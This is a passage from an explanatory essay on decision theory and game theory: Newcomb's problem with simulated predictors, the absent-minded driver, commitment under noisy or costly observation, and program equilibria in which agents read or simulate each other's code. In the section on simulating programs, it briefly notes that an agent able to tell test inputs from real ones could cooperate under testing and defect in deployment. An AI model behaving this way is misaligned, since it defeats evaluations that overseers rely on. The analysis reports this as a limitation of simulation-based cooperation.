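| | She is real, and the copy took one box | She is real, and the copy took both | She is the copy, and the real participant will take one box | She is the copy, and the real participant will take both |
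|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |

If she is real, taking one box instead of two costs $1,000, whatever the copy did. If she is the copy, it gains the real participant $1,000,000, whatever the real participant does later. Under CDT, the advantage of taking one box is therefore

½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500.

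CDT recommends taking one box here, and the advantage it assigns to doing so does not depend on the predictor's accuracy. Under EDT the advantage is $999,000 × R, which is nearly twice CDT's figure when the predictor is accurate, because EDT also counts the agent's choice as evidence of what the other copy of her does.

CDT recommends that she take one box as long as her probability of being the copy is above 1/1,001. She is in much the same position as an agent that doesn't know whether the predictor has examined it yet. Someone who first hears of the problem in front of the boxes normally can't influence the forecast, but this participant may be part of the process that produces it.

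The calculation depends on what the copy cares about. If it cared only about itself, its choice would not affect anything it cared about, so the participant should decide as if she were real, and CDT would recommend taking both boxes. Neal finds it bizarre for the copy not to care about the participant, since its thoughts are nearly identical to hers and it is never sure that it isn't her.

The argument also fails if the participant can rule out being the copy, for example because she thinks a simulation could not be conscious. Neal would then treat the case like prediction from categories and take both boxes. He also accepts that one could deny that the simulation case is a Newcomb problem, because the participant is no longer sure that the predictor has already filled the boxes. He says Newcomb problems with nearly perfect predictors would then be impossible. Either way, he thinks the appeal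 of taking one box when the predictor is almost never wrong does not support EDT over CDT.

### The absent-minded driver

Game theorists have a simple model of an agent that cannot tell which of several decisions it is making. A driver needs to leave a road at the second of two identical-looking exits, but when he reaches one, he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0 to him, leaving at the second 4, and driving past both 1. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) credits the game to Piccione and Rubinstein, and defines absent-mindedness as being unable to remember whether one has already made a decision.

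Because he can't distinguish the exits, his policy has to be the same at both. If he drives on with probability p at each exit, the policy is worth

V(p) = 4 × p(1 − p) + 1 × p² = 4p − 3p².

Always leaving is worth 0 and always driving on is worth 1. The best policy is to drive on with probability 2/3, which is worth 4/3. The best probability depends on the payoffs. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), only leaving at the second exit counts as a success, so the best policy is to drive on with probability 1/2.

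Suppose the driver has adopted the policy of 2/3 and now reaches an exit. He always reaches the first exit, and he reaches the second on two trips out of three, so three fifths of the exits he comes to are first exits. If he uses this as his probability of being at the first exit, leaving now is worth 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. If he is at the first exit and drives on, he will follow his policy at the second, which is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2. Driving on is therefore worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6. Since the two acts are worth the same, he has no reason to depart from his policy.

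This result depends on his beliefs about where he is. If he thought he was equally likely to be at either exit, leaving would be worth 2 and driving on 1.5, so he would leave.

Under CDT, the driver's present act has no effect on what he does at the other exit. If his policy were always to leave, he could only be at the first exit. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) explains that under CDT he should then drive on once and leave at the next exit. The policy is therefore unstable, because an agent that expects to follow it has a reason to do something else.

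When the predictor in Newcomb's problem simulates the agent, the simulated copy is like the absent-minded driver at the first exit, and the real participant is like the driver at the second. A single policy determines both choices, and the agent has to decide without knowing whether it is the copy or the real participant.

### Predictors that sample the policy

The calculation for one copy assumes that the predictor always predicts what the copy does. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer ask whether doubt about being the copy can lead CDT to the best policy more generally. One of their examples is a predictor that is right 75 percent of the time. It tosses a coin and, on heads, fills the opaque box at random. On tails, it runs one copy and fills the box only if the copy takes one box.

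Philosophers disagree about what probability the agent should assign to being the copy. "Halfers" keep the probability of tails at 1/2 and divide it equally between the copy and the real agent, so the copy gets 1/4. "Thirders" give each position a probability proportional to the expected number of agents in it, as the driver did with his exits. The real agent is present whichever way the coin lands and the copy only on tails, so the copy gets 1/3. With the usual prizes, CDT recommends taking one box on either view.

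Thirders and halfers reach different answers when the predictor is barely better than chance. A predictor can achieve accuracy R by running a copy of the agent with probability 2R − 1 and otherwise deciding at random whether to fill the box. For thirders, CDT recommends taking one box when R exceeds 0.5005, the same threshold above which a policy of taking one box is better ex ante. For halfers, the threshold is about 0.501, so a halfer who follows CDT takes both boxes when R is between these two figures, although the best policy is to take one.

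This match between thirding and the best policy is an instance of a general result. Suppose a predictor runs the agent a fixed number of times and responds to the acts it sees. Cooper and colleagues prove that the ex ante best policy is then always among the policies that CDT allows thirders to follow. With a generalised form of thirding, the result extends to any predictor whose response changes smoothly with the probabilities of the agent's acts, even one that runs no copies. Under these beliefs, CDT favours an act only if shifting the policy slightly towards that act would raise the policy's ex ante value. No small shift improves the best policy, so an agent that expects to follow that policy has no reason, under CDT, to deviate from it.

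CDT can allow bad policies too. In one of the paper's examples, Dorothea and her twin Theodora face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Theodora has to choose twice, with a drug erasing her memory in between, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Each time, Theodora behaves as if she had run three copies of Dorothea and followed the majority with probability 5/6. Dorothea should therefore think there is a 6/7 chance that she is one of the six copies. Her best policy is to cooperate about 88 percent of the time, which is worth about 2.19. CDT allows this policy, but it also allows her worst one, which is to cooperate about 36 percent of the time and is worth about 1.68.

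The result fails for predictors with a sharp threshold. Suppose a demon poisons a bottle of wine if it predicts that the agent has any chance of drinking it. Good wine is worth 1 to the agent, no wine 0 and poisoned wine −100, so the best policy is never to drink. But an agent that expects never to drink can infer that the wine is safe. Drinking is then worth 1 if it is the real agent, and makes no difference if it is the demon's copy, because it expects the real agent not to drink. CDT therefore recommends drinking. Cooper and colleagues prove that no reasonable theory of where the agent might be can make the best policy acceptable to CDT in this case.

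A predictor could not reliably apply the demon's rule by running copies of the agent. If the agent had a 1 in 1,000 chance of drinking, there would be a 37 percent chance that none of 1,000 copies drank, so the demon has to read the agent's probabilities directly. Cooper and colleagues show that their results depend on the agent randomising independently at each point where it acts.

A more basic objection is that two agents may choose alike even though each knows which one it is, as with twins who reason in the same way but wear shoes of different colours. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with anything whose behaviour matches its own. That would extend CDT's good results to the twins, but a follower of CDT can reply that she knows which twin she is from the colour of her shoes. The case for taking only one box is much stronger when the agent cannot tell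 which one it is.

Doubt about one's location can also lead away from the best policy. The forum post *Lucky Omega Problem* describes a programmer who submits a program to play a Prisoner's Dilemma against one that Omega picks at random. The random program is always told that the two are identical, while the submitted program is told this only if it is true. According to the post, when the submitted program is told that they are identical, it should conclude that it is probably the random one, and CDT then recommends cooperating for the programmer's sake. Updateless choice recommends defecting, because the programmer would have done best to submit a program that never cooperates. Omega was not predicting anyone, so the submission did not affect which program it picked.

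### Why several copies can make it best to randomise

A predictor that cannot simulate a participant exactly might run several copies with small random differences and follow the majority. Some copies might choose differently because they were distracted at a crucial point, but Neal considers only differences that arise because participants deliberately randomise. He supposes that the predictor runs three copies, and that each of them and the real participant takes one box with probability p. The chance that at least two copies take one box is

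q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³,

and the real participant expects $1,000,000 × q + $1,000 × (1 − p).

The best p is about 0.99983. If p is slightly below 1, the participant sometimes gets the extra $1,000, and the box stays full unless at least two of the three copies take both boxes. For a small chance e of taking both boxes, the expected gain is $1,000 × e and the expected loss is about $3,000,000 × e². The gain exceeds the loss when e is below about 1 in 3,000, and the difference is greatest when e is about 1 in 6,000.

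Randomising in this way yields only eight cents more than always taking one box. If the large prize were $10,000, the best p would be about 0.983 and the advantage about $8.40. Neal cares less about the size of the gain than about its existence, because randomising separately could not help if the real participant and the copies were a single person who necessarily made one choice.

The participant reaches the same probability by asking which of the four she is. There is a 1/4 chance that she is real, in which case taking one box costs $1,000. There is a 3/4 chance that she is a copy, but then her choice matters only if the other two copies disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). Under both CDT and EDT, her advantage from taking one box is therefore

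¾ × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000 − ¼ × $1,000.

This is zero at the best p. She would prefer to take both boxes more often if p were slightly higher and less often if it were slightly lower, so she has no reason to move away from the best p.

By the same formula, always taking both boxes is also stable, although it yields much less, only $1,000. If everyone takes both boxes, p is zero and the other two copies never disagree. No copy can then change the forecast alone, and taking one box would only risk losing the $1,000. With one copy, CDT always recommends taking one box, but with three it may not. An agent that can settle its policy before the predictor examines it avoids this problem, because it chooses for itself and all three copies at once.

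### Limits on simulation

Even a perfect copy may choose differently from a participant who decides by a truly unpredictable coin toss. If the participant instead uses a pseudo-random method, such as adding the digits in a phone number, a perfect copy would produce the same result. A predictor that can read a program may be able to calculate the probability of each act directly, without running the program repeatedly.

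An agent that sees the forecast before acting can also make a correct forecast impossible. Neal notes that in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, a participant might take both boxes if the normally opaque one is full and only that box if it is empty. The predictor will then be wrong about her whatever it puts in the box. A more accurate simulation would not help, because the simulated participant must also see a full or empty box and will do the opposite of what its contents imply. A predictor avoids this problem if it needs to know only what she would do on seeing a full box.

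The predictor also has to finish the simulation before the participant starts deliberating. Neal suggests using a computer that runs the simulation faster than real time or, fancifully, a strong gravitational field that slows the participant's time. The longer an agent thinks, the more computation the simulation takes. If the agent and the predictor try to simulate each other, they may both run forever unless one of them stops early.

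The agent itself has to compute the best policy. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) shows that even approximating the best policy is hard in general when an agent can forget what it has done. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) applies learning algorithms to such problems, using CDT and compatible beliefs when the agent is absent-minded. Predicting what an agent will do may be much easier than finding the best policy, particularly if the agent follows a simple rule.

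For a human participant, the main obstacle may be getting enough information about the brain, rather than computing power. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, asks whether physics would let an outsider learn enough about a brain to predict it without destroying it. He quotes the physicist Niels Bohr, who thought that tracing the role of each atom in an animal's organs would kill the animal. Quantum mechanics also forbids exactly copying an unknown quantum state. If thoughts depend on details at that level, the predictor could not get the information it needed to start the simulation, however fast its computer. If they depend only on coarser features of the brain, a good copy may be possible. Aaronson and Neal both consider this an open scientific question. Neal suspects that close copies are possible in principle but that some of them would choose differently from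 the original.

These obstacles are much smaller for a program on an ordinary digital computer. A predictor can copy the program's exact state and run the copy on a faster machine. If the program's surroundings are also artificial, the predictor can forecast its choice perfectly. Neal does not assume that such a program should choose as a human should, partly because it is unclear whether two identical runs would be two conscious beings or one.

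### When the agent can simulate the predictor

Sometimes the agent has more computing power than the predictor and can work out the forecast, and therefore what is in the opaque box. Once the agent knows the contents, EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both boxes. The extra computing power may not be an advantage, because the predictor may be able to tell that the agent will use its knowledge this way.

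Suppose a weak predictor runs the agent's program for at most 1,000 steps. It fills the opaque box if the program has chosen to take only that box by then, and otherwise leaves it empty. Three programs face this predictor, and each has enough time to reproduce everything the predictor does.

| Program | What the predictor sees | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box immediately | A choice of one box | $1,000,000 |
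| Work out the forecast, then take both boxes | No choice within 1,000 steps | $1,000 |
| Work out the forecast, then take one box regardless | No choice within 1,000 steps | $0 |

The second program correctly calculates that the box is empty, but the box is empty only because the calculation took so long. Its programmer would have earned $999,000 more by making it choose one box at once. The third program would do just as well as the first if the predictor could skip to the program's last instruction and see that the calculation makes no difference. Depending on the predictor, then, the agent may need to commit only to ignoring the forecast, or it may have to commit to not calculating it at all.

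An EDT agent only needs to avoid learning the forecast, just as it does better not to look into the opaque box before choosing. A CDT agent must also commit to taking one box before the predictor runs its program. Neither step helps if the predictor, like the one that uses only age, can't tell which agents use the forecast.

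## How clearly a rival must observe a commitment

The predictor in Newcomb's problem acts on its evidence by assumption, but a business competitor or an enemy general decides how much weight to give to what they see. In Schelling's story of the painting, the buyer gained from his bond because the dealer saw it and took it seriously. If the dealer had only glimpsed it, his response would have depended on what he already expected the buyer to do.

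### The first-mover advantage

In 1934 the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg analysed two firms that sell the same product and each choose how much to make. If one firm can commit to a large output before the other chooses, the second firm does best to produce less, and the first earns more than it would if they chose at the same time. Economists call this gain the first-mover advantage.

*Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell 1995) asks whether the first firm keeps its advantage if the second firm sees the first firm's choice imperfectly. In its example, which *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy 2016) reproduces, a leader and a follower each choose between two outputs, C and S. C is the output a firm would choose if both moved at once. S is the firm's output in Stackelberg's story, which is large for the leader and small for the follower. The leader's payoff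 comes first.

| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader plays C | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

The leader gets 1 more from C than from S whatever the follower does, and the follower does best by matching the leader. If they move simultaneously, both play C and each get 4. If the follower sees the leader's move clearly, the leader gets 5 from S and 4 from C, so it plays S, and the follower's payoff drops from 4 to 2.

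The leader is in the same position as an agent in Newcomb's problem with smaller prizes. The leader gains 2 if the follower plays S, as with a full opaque box, and gains 1 by playing C, as with the transparent box. Committing to S therefore increases the leader's expected payoff if it raises the chance that the follower plays S by more than 50 percentage points. If the follower were a machine that always played the move a signal indicated, the signal would have to be right more than 75 percent of the time for the commitment to benefit the leader.

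### Why slight noise can remove the advantage

Suppose the follower receives a signal, s or c, that reports the leader's move correctly 99 percent of the time. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. It is pure if neither player randomises.

The leader does not play S in any pure equilibrium. A follower that was certain of S would treat a report of C as an error and play S after either signal. The leader could then switch to C without changing the follower's move, and get 6 instead of 5. If the leader plays C, the follower plays C after either signal, and the leader has no reason to change. This is the only pure equilibrium, and it gives the leader 4, the same as if the follower had seen nothing.

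Bagwell showed that this holds for a general class of games. If every signal has some chance of occurring after every move, and the follower has a single best reply to each move, then the game with noisy observation has the same pure-strategy equilibrium outcomes as the simultaneous game, whether the error rate is one in a hundred or one in a million.

The follower uses Bayes' rule to interpret the signal. Let x be the probability it gives to S before the signal arrives, and ε the error rate. After signal c, the odds of C against S are (1 − x)(1 − ε) to xε. In Bagwell's example the follower should play the move it thinks the leader more likely made, so it should play C after signal c only if 1 − x is greater than ε, and S after signal s only if x is greater than ε. That is, it should believe a report only if the reported move was initially more likely than an error. In a pure equilibrium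 the follower is already certain of the leader's move, so it gives any other move probability zero, and a signal with any chance of error cannot change its mind.

In the equilibrium where both play C, the follower forecasts the leader's move correctly. But it forecasts C for every leader, like the predictor that forecasts two-boxing for everyone, so a leader gains nothing by committing to S.

### Equilibria in which the players randomise

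van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on leaving out mixed equilibria, in which players randomise. Bagwell had calculated these for his example but based his claim on the pure ones. With 1 percent noise there are three equilibria.

| | Leader plays S | Follower plays S after signal s | Follower plays S after signal c | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
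|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Never | Never | Never | 4 | 4 |
| Mixed, low commitment | 1% | 51% | Never | 4.01 | 3.97 |
| Mixed, high commitment | 99% | Always | 49% | 4.99 | 2.01 |

In the last row, the leader plays C with probability 0.01, which is exactly the error rate. A follower that receives signal c therefore thinks each move equally likely and is willing to randomise. It plays C just often enough that the leader gets 4.99 from either move. For an error rate ε, the leader's payoff in this equilibrium is

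5 − ε/(1 − 2ε).

This comes to about 4.88 with 10 percent noise and 4.5 with 25 percent. Above 25 percent noise, the high-commitment equilibrium disappears. Turocy found the same limit by computing the equilibria at each level of accuracy, and it matches the 75 percent accuracy that a mechanical follower would need. He also found high-commitment equilibria when the signal is right at most 25 percent of the time, because a strategic follower can infer the opposite of what the signal indicates. Newcomb's predictor would take the same signal at face value and keep putting the money in the wrong boxes.

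Van Damme and Hurkens showed that Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) extended the analysis to several leaders and followers. It found that, unless the payoffs coincide in special ways, equilibria with small noise always come close to at least one outcome that players could reach by reasoning backwards with perfect observation.

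The leader may not get the payoff from the good equilibrium, even though that equilibrium exists. In this high-commitment equilibrium, the leader plays S 99 times in 100, but it has no positive reason to keep to that exact frequency, because both moves give it the same payoff. Van Damme and Hurkens combined two existing theories of how rational players choose among equilibria, and the combined theory selects this one. Someone who rejects those theories can accept all the calculations and still expect the leader to get 4.

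### When looking costs something

A follower can sometimes see the leader's move perfectly but has to pay to look. Várdy (2004) showed in *The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs* that the leader then loses the whole advantage in every pure equilibrium, however small the price. The follower won't pay to confirm a move it is already sure of, and a leader that knows the follower won't look has no reason to play S.

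In Bagwell's example, randomising can again preserve the leader's advantage. Suppose looking lowers the follower's payoff by 0.01. If the leader plays C one time in a hundred, looking also gains the follower an average of 0.01, because it can then reply to C with C and get 4 instead of 3. The follower is therefore willing to look half the time and play S whenever it hasn't looked. A leader that plays C gets 4 if the follower looks and 6 if it doesn't, an average of 5, which is the same as it gets for certain by playing S. The leader keeps its full advantage in this equilibrium, even though the follower looks only half the time.

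Mixed equilibria don't always preserve the value of commitment. *The Fragility of Commitment* finds that in many standard games, including the usual models of firms that compete on quantity or price, a small cost of observing the leader's move reduces equilibrium payoffs to what they would be if nobody could see it. Commitment regains its value in a quantal-response equilibrium, where players make mistakes but choose better options more often than worse ones. The follower then can't be sure what the leader did, so it can learn something by looking.

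The value of commitment also depends on what the follower can see. Morgan and Várdy's *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* (2005) compares contests, where the follower can pay to see how much effort the leader made, with tournaments, where it can pay to see how effective that effort was. Any cost of looking destroys the value of commitment in the contests, but in the tournaments the value survives if the cost is small enough. This is because the follower can work out the leader's effort from the equilibrium without looking, but not its effectiveness, which depends partly on luck.

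### What a follower usually still has to learn

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, argue that these negative results rarely apply outside the models. The results require a follower to be completely certain of a move it hasn't seen. Real followers have doubts about a leader's preferences, beliefs and rationality, so observing the move is worth something to them, and commitment can therefore still work.

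In Bagwell's example, a little doubt about what the leader will play is enough for an equilibrium in which ordinary leaders play S for certain. Suppose the signal is wrong 1 percent of the time, and 2 percent of leaders always play C, because their costs differ or they make mistakes. If all other leaders play S, a follower that receives signal c should be about 67 percent sure that the leader played C, so it acts on the signal. An ordinary leader then gets 4.98 from S and 4.02 from C, so it plays S. Without the follower's doubt, playing S for certain could not be part of an equilibrium.

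The equilibrium in which every ordinary leader plays C is still possible, because the follower would then treat signal s as an error. It disappears if, in addition, more than 1 percent of leaders always play S. The follower should then treat both signals as accurate whatever the ordinary leaders do, so the ordinary leaders should all play S. The unusual leaders can be very rare, but they must be more common than errors in the signal.

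Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer measure the value of the information by comparing a follower that sees the leader's move with one that doesn't, while the leader knows only the probability p that the follower can see. This separates the effect of seeing the move from the effect of the leader knowing that the follower can see it. In Bagwell's example, the follower gets 4 if the leader knows it can't see and only 2 if the leader knows it can, and the leader's knowledge causes the loss.

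Their set-up also distinguishes a signal that is sometimes wrong from one that is sometimes missing. Suppose that in Bagwell's example the follower sees the leader's move perfectly with probability p and otherwise sees nothing. If the follower expects S, a leader that switches to C gets 4 when the follower sees it and 6 when it doesn't. The leader therefore gains nothing on average by switching if p is at least one half, and can commit to S without randomising. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer's example has different payoffs, and there the leader commits for certain if p is at least three quarters. When a follower sees C, it knows the leader played C, so commitment can work even if the follower sees nothing half the time, whereas it may fail with a signal that is always present but only 99 percent accurate.

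Information can also be accurate but coarse. In *The Limits of Commitment*, Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier consider a leader that can commit only to a set of actions, such as a range of outputs. If the ranges don't overlap and together cover every possible output, the leader's payoff lies between what it would get by moving at the same time as its rival and what it would get with full commitment. With more complicated sets, its payoff may be lower than both.

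### Huck and Müller's experiment

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested Bagwell's result on economics undergraduates at Humboldt University in Berlin. The payoffs differed from Bagwell's, but the equilibria were the same. The leader earned an extra 1.60 Deutschmarks by playing C, and an extra 3.20 if the follower played S. The experiment had three versions, each with 20 leaders and 20 followers. Each student played five rounds in the same role, against a different opponent each time.

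In the versions with noise, each leader stuck a written choice inside an open envelope and drew one of 100 numbered chips, which determined whether the follower's signal was correct. The experimenters then wrote the signal on the outside and sealed the envelope. The follower read the signal, wrote down a reply, and only then opened the envelope. Huck and Müller later ran a ten-round session with 22 new participants at the higher noise level. The last column of the table, calculated from their results, gives the rate at which followers played S against leaders who had played S, minus the rate against leaders who had played C.

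| Signal wrong | Rounds | Leaders playing S in first round | In last round | In all rounds | Difference in followers' replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 5 | 75% | 70% | 77% | 0.85 |
| 1% | 5 | 65% | 95% | 83% | 0.66 |
| 10% | 5 | 35% | 70% | 51% | 0.74 |
| 10% | 10 | 27% | 82% | 71% | 0.69 |

In the first rounds with 10 percent noise, most leaders played C, much as Bagwell predicted, but they moved towards S as they gained experience. The difference in followers' replies was above one half in every version, so leaders earned more on average by playing S. Leaders played S even more often with 1 percent noise than with none, which Huck and Müller attribute partly to boredom in the version without noise.

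Followers mostly treated the signal as if it were the leader's actual move. After signal s, they played C, as the pure equilibrium requires, in only 16 of 212 cases. When followers saw the actual move, they answered S with C slightly more often, in about 10 percent of cases, apparently to punish leaders for taking the larger share.

The followers' trust may have been naive, but it was justified. In 19 of the 20 noisy rounds, the share of leaders who played C and the share who played S were both higher than the error rate, so a follower who knew these shares should have acted on the signal, whichever move it showed. The exception was the second round of the longer session, when only one leader in 11 played C. The followers in that round were right to have the kind of doubt that Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer describe.

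The experiment gives stronger evidence against the pure equilibrium than for van Damme and Hurkens's mixed one. Few followers received signal c in the later rounds, so Huck and Müller could barely test whether followers randomised as the mixed equilibrium requires. They also suggest that with more than two possible outputs, play might settle between the two outcomes. Their published article, *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (2000), reports four versions of the game and again finds no support for Bagwell's result among experienced players.

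### Learning a commitment from a record

Sometimes the leader commits to a probability that a follower can learn only from past behaviour. A security service might randomise which of several targets it guards each day, while an attacker watches for a few weeks before choosing one to attack. Muthukumar and Sahai (2019), in *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, study a follower that sees a finite number of the leader's moves, estimates the probabilities from their frequencies, and chooses the best reply to that estimate.

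In Bagwell's example, a leader whose probabilities were perfectly visible could do better than 5. If it plays S exactly half the time, the follower is indifferent, and if the follower then plays S, the leader gets 5.5 on average. As with the predictor that fills the box for anyone at least half likely to take one box, the best policy is right at the threshold.

That policy is unreliable when the follower sees only a finite record. Suppose the follower has seen 100 moves and plays S if at least half of them were S. A leader that plays S with probability 0.5 meets this standard only 54 percent of the time, and its average payoff is about 4.58. If it plays S with probability 0.6, it nearly always meets the standard and averages about 5.37. A longer record doesn't help a leader that stays at the threshold. With 10,000 moves, the average payoff is about 4.51 at a probability of 0.5 and about 5.48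 at 0.52.

Muthukumar and Sahai prove that an ideal commitment that involves randomising fails in this way in most games where the players' interests are not directly opposed. The leader can fix this by moving the commitment slightly away from the threshold, and by less as the record grows longer, so that its payoff approaches the ideal. They also find that a leader can gain very little by misleading the follower about its probabilities.

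These results don't contradict Bagwell's, because Muthukumar and Sahai assume that the follower will use the record rather than ignore it. Their follower doesn't know the leader's payoffs, so it can't work out in advance what the leader will do. It also assumes that the leader will keep to the same probabilities.

### Mechanical and strategic observers

Suppose Newcomb's predictor relies on a brain scan that is right 50.1 percent of the time, both for people who take one box and for people who take two. If the predictor always follows the scan, committing to one box raises the chance that the opaque box is full by 0.2 percentage points. With the usual prizes of $1,000,000 and $1,000, that adds $2,000 to the expected payoff, more than the $1,000 given up by leaving the other box.

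A predictor that is free to ignore the scan and wants only to make as many correct forecasts as possible should follow it only if between 49.9 and 50.1 percent of people take one box. With any other share, it would be right more often by always forecasting the more common choice, and an agent's commitment to one box would change the reading but not the forecast. A signal slightly better than chance is therefore enough if the observer follows it mechanically, but a strategic observer will use it only if it adds to what the observer already knew.

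The driver in Parfit's story is a strategic observer, because he wants the reward and nothing obliges him to act on what he sees in a traveller's face. Suppose he reads faces with 99 percent accuracy and stops only if he thinks he is more likely than not to be paid. If he believes that one traveller in five would keep a promise to pay, he is 96 percent sure of his reward when a traveller looks honest to him. If he believes that only one in a thousand would, he is 9 percent sure, and he drives on. So a traveller's commitment to pay gets him home only if the driver already thinks that more than one traveller in a hundred would keep his word.

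## How little two agents need to know about each other to cooperate

In Parfit's hitchhiker problem, only the driver has to forecast what the other person will do. In a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once, each agent would like the other's choice to depend on a forecast of its own choice. Suppose each agent starts with 1 and can cooperate by giving up 1 so that the other agent gets G. If G is 3, the payoffs are as follows, with the row agent's first.

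| | Column agent cooperates | Column agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Row agent defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the agents know nothing about each other, each gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. But suppose one agent's defection would lower the chance that the other cooperates by D. Defecting then gains that agent 1 but loses it G × D on average, where G is the benefit it gets from the other's cooperation. Cooperating is therefore better if D is more than 1/G, which is one third when G is 3. D is a difference in prediction rates, like a − b in Newcomb's problem.

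### Reading the other agent's code

In a program game, each player submits a computer program that receives the other program's source code and then cooperates or defects. In a 2004 paper, Moshe Tennenholtz called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. In the simplest cooperative example, both players submit a program that cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against everything else. A player who switches to any other program gets at most 1, instead of the 3 from mutual cooperation.

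In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out that this equilibrium is fragile. If two people write slightly different versions of the program, the versions defect against each other.

Tennenholtz proved that comparing code can support any outcome that the players could reach by choosing their strategies independently, as long as each gets at least its minimax payoff. This is the payoff a player can secure when the others try to minimize it, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 1. So full transparency also supports lopsided outcomes, in which one agent always cooperates and the other cooperates only some of the time.

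Other programs look for a proof about their opponent. One of them cooperates only if it can prove, in at most k symbols, that the opponent will cooperate with it. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that two such programs find the proofs and cooperate if k is large enough, even though each must first prove that the other will cooperate. The program never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, because its proof system proves only true statements.

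*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) settled what happens when a program that cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate meets one that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other and each proof into an equally long proof, so the two programs must choose opposite acts. Since nobody can exploit the first program, it defects and the second cooperates.

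Language models can do some of this reading without formal proofs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models 239 programs for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model was right 88 percent of the time when the programs' names were hidden, and 84 percent when random strings replaced every name in the code. These totals don't show how often the model mistook a defector for a cooperator, which is the more harmful error.

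Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had a model write programs over ten rounds, revising them after seeing the opponent's last version. The programs inspected the opponent's code most in the first round and later relied mainly on the opponent's past behavior, which isn't available to agents that meet only once.

### Running the other agent's program

An agent can also predict what a program will do by running it. In 2019 Oesterheld described a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies its move. When two of these programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one of the simulated programs cooperates outright. Every program above it in the chain copies that move, so both players cooperate for certain. The chain contains 99 simulations on average if ε is 1 percent, and would never end if ε were zero.

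A program that always defects reduces this opponent's chance of cooperating from 1 to ε, so D is 1 − ε. Cooperating is better as long as ε is below 1 − 1/G, which is two thirds when G is 3.

The simulating program doesn't need to understand its opponent's code, so it can deal with a large neural network about which it could prove very little. It also treats two programs alike if they behave alike. But simulation works only if the opponent acts in it as it will in the real game. Duclaux and colleagues note that an opponent that can tell test inputs from real ones can cooperate on the tests and defect in the real game.

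With three players, each program has two others to simulate. Each simulation then starts 2 − 2ε more on average, so the number of simulations can grow without limit when ε is small. Cooper and colleagues avoid this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers, which determines how many levels of simulation are left. They prove that simulation can then support any achievable outcome that gives every player more than its minimax payoff. They also show that without shared random numbers, simulation cannot support every outcome that comparing code can.

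### Seeing part of a program

Duclaux and colleagues also consider programs that receive only a probability distribution over what the opponent might be. They prove that if each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent but acts differently, the pure equilibria produce only outcomes that were already equilibria of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means both players defect. Knowing who wrote the opponent, how long its code is and when it was finished would still leave D at zero if none of this distinguished cooperators from defectors. Newcomb predictors that go only by age have the same limitation.

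In their experiments, eight programs played a Prisoner's Dilemma equivalent to the one above, with G at 3, and programs that earned more became more common. With full transparency, every simulated population ended up cooperating completely. As the programs learned less about each other, cooperation fell both in the most cooperative equilibrium and in the populations, except in narrow ranges at low transparency.

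These results depend on which eight programs took part and on an unproved assumption about how two pairs of them would play. Under the opposite assumption, 95.9 percent of the populations with full transparency reached full cooperation.

### Recognising people who cooperate

People have no source code to exchange, but they can form impressions of each other. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier asks how reliable these impressions must be. He contrasts a straightforward maximiser, who defects whenever that benefits her most, with a constrained maximiser, who cooperates with people she expects to cooperate and defects against the rest. As Koons (1994) explains, Gauthier's central argument assumes that others are more likely to take someone for a constrained maximiser if she is one. Gauthier calls people translucent if others can judge their dispositions better than chance but not infallibly.

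He gives mutual cooperation a value of 2/3, mutual defection 1/3, exploiting someone 1 and being exploited 0. Cooperating thus costs 1/3 and gives the other person 2/3, as if G were 2. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. Let p be the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and q the chance that a straightforward maximiser exploits a constrained one when they meet. The two dispositions are then worth

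Constrained: 1/3 + rp × 1/3 − (1 − r)q × 1/3

Straightforward: 1/3 + rq × 2/3.

Both start from the 1/3 that people get when neither cooperates. A constrained maximiser gains 1/3 when she meets and recognises another, and loses 1/3 when a straightforward maximiser exploits her. A straightforward maximiser gains 2/3 when he finds a victim. The constrained disposition is worth more if rp is greater than (1 − r)q + 2rq. Dividing by rq gives Gauthier's condition:

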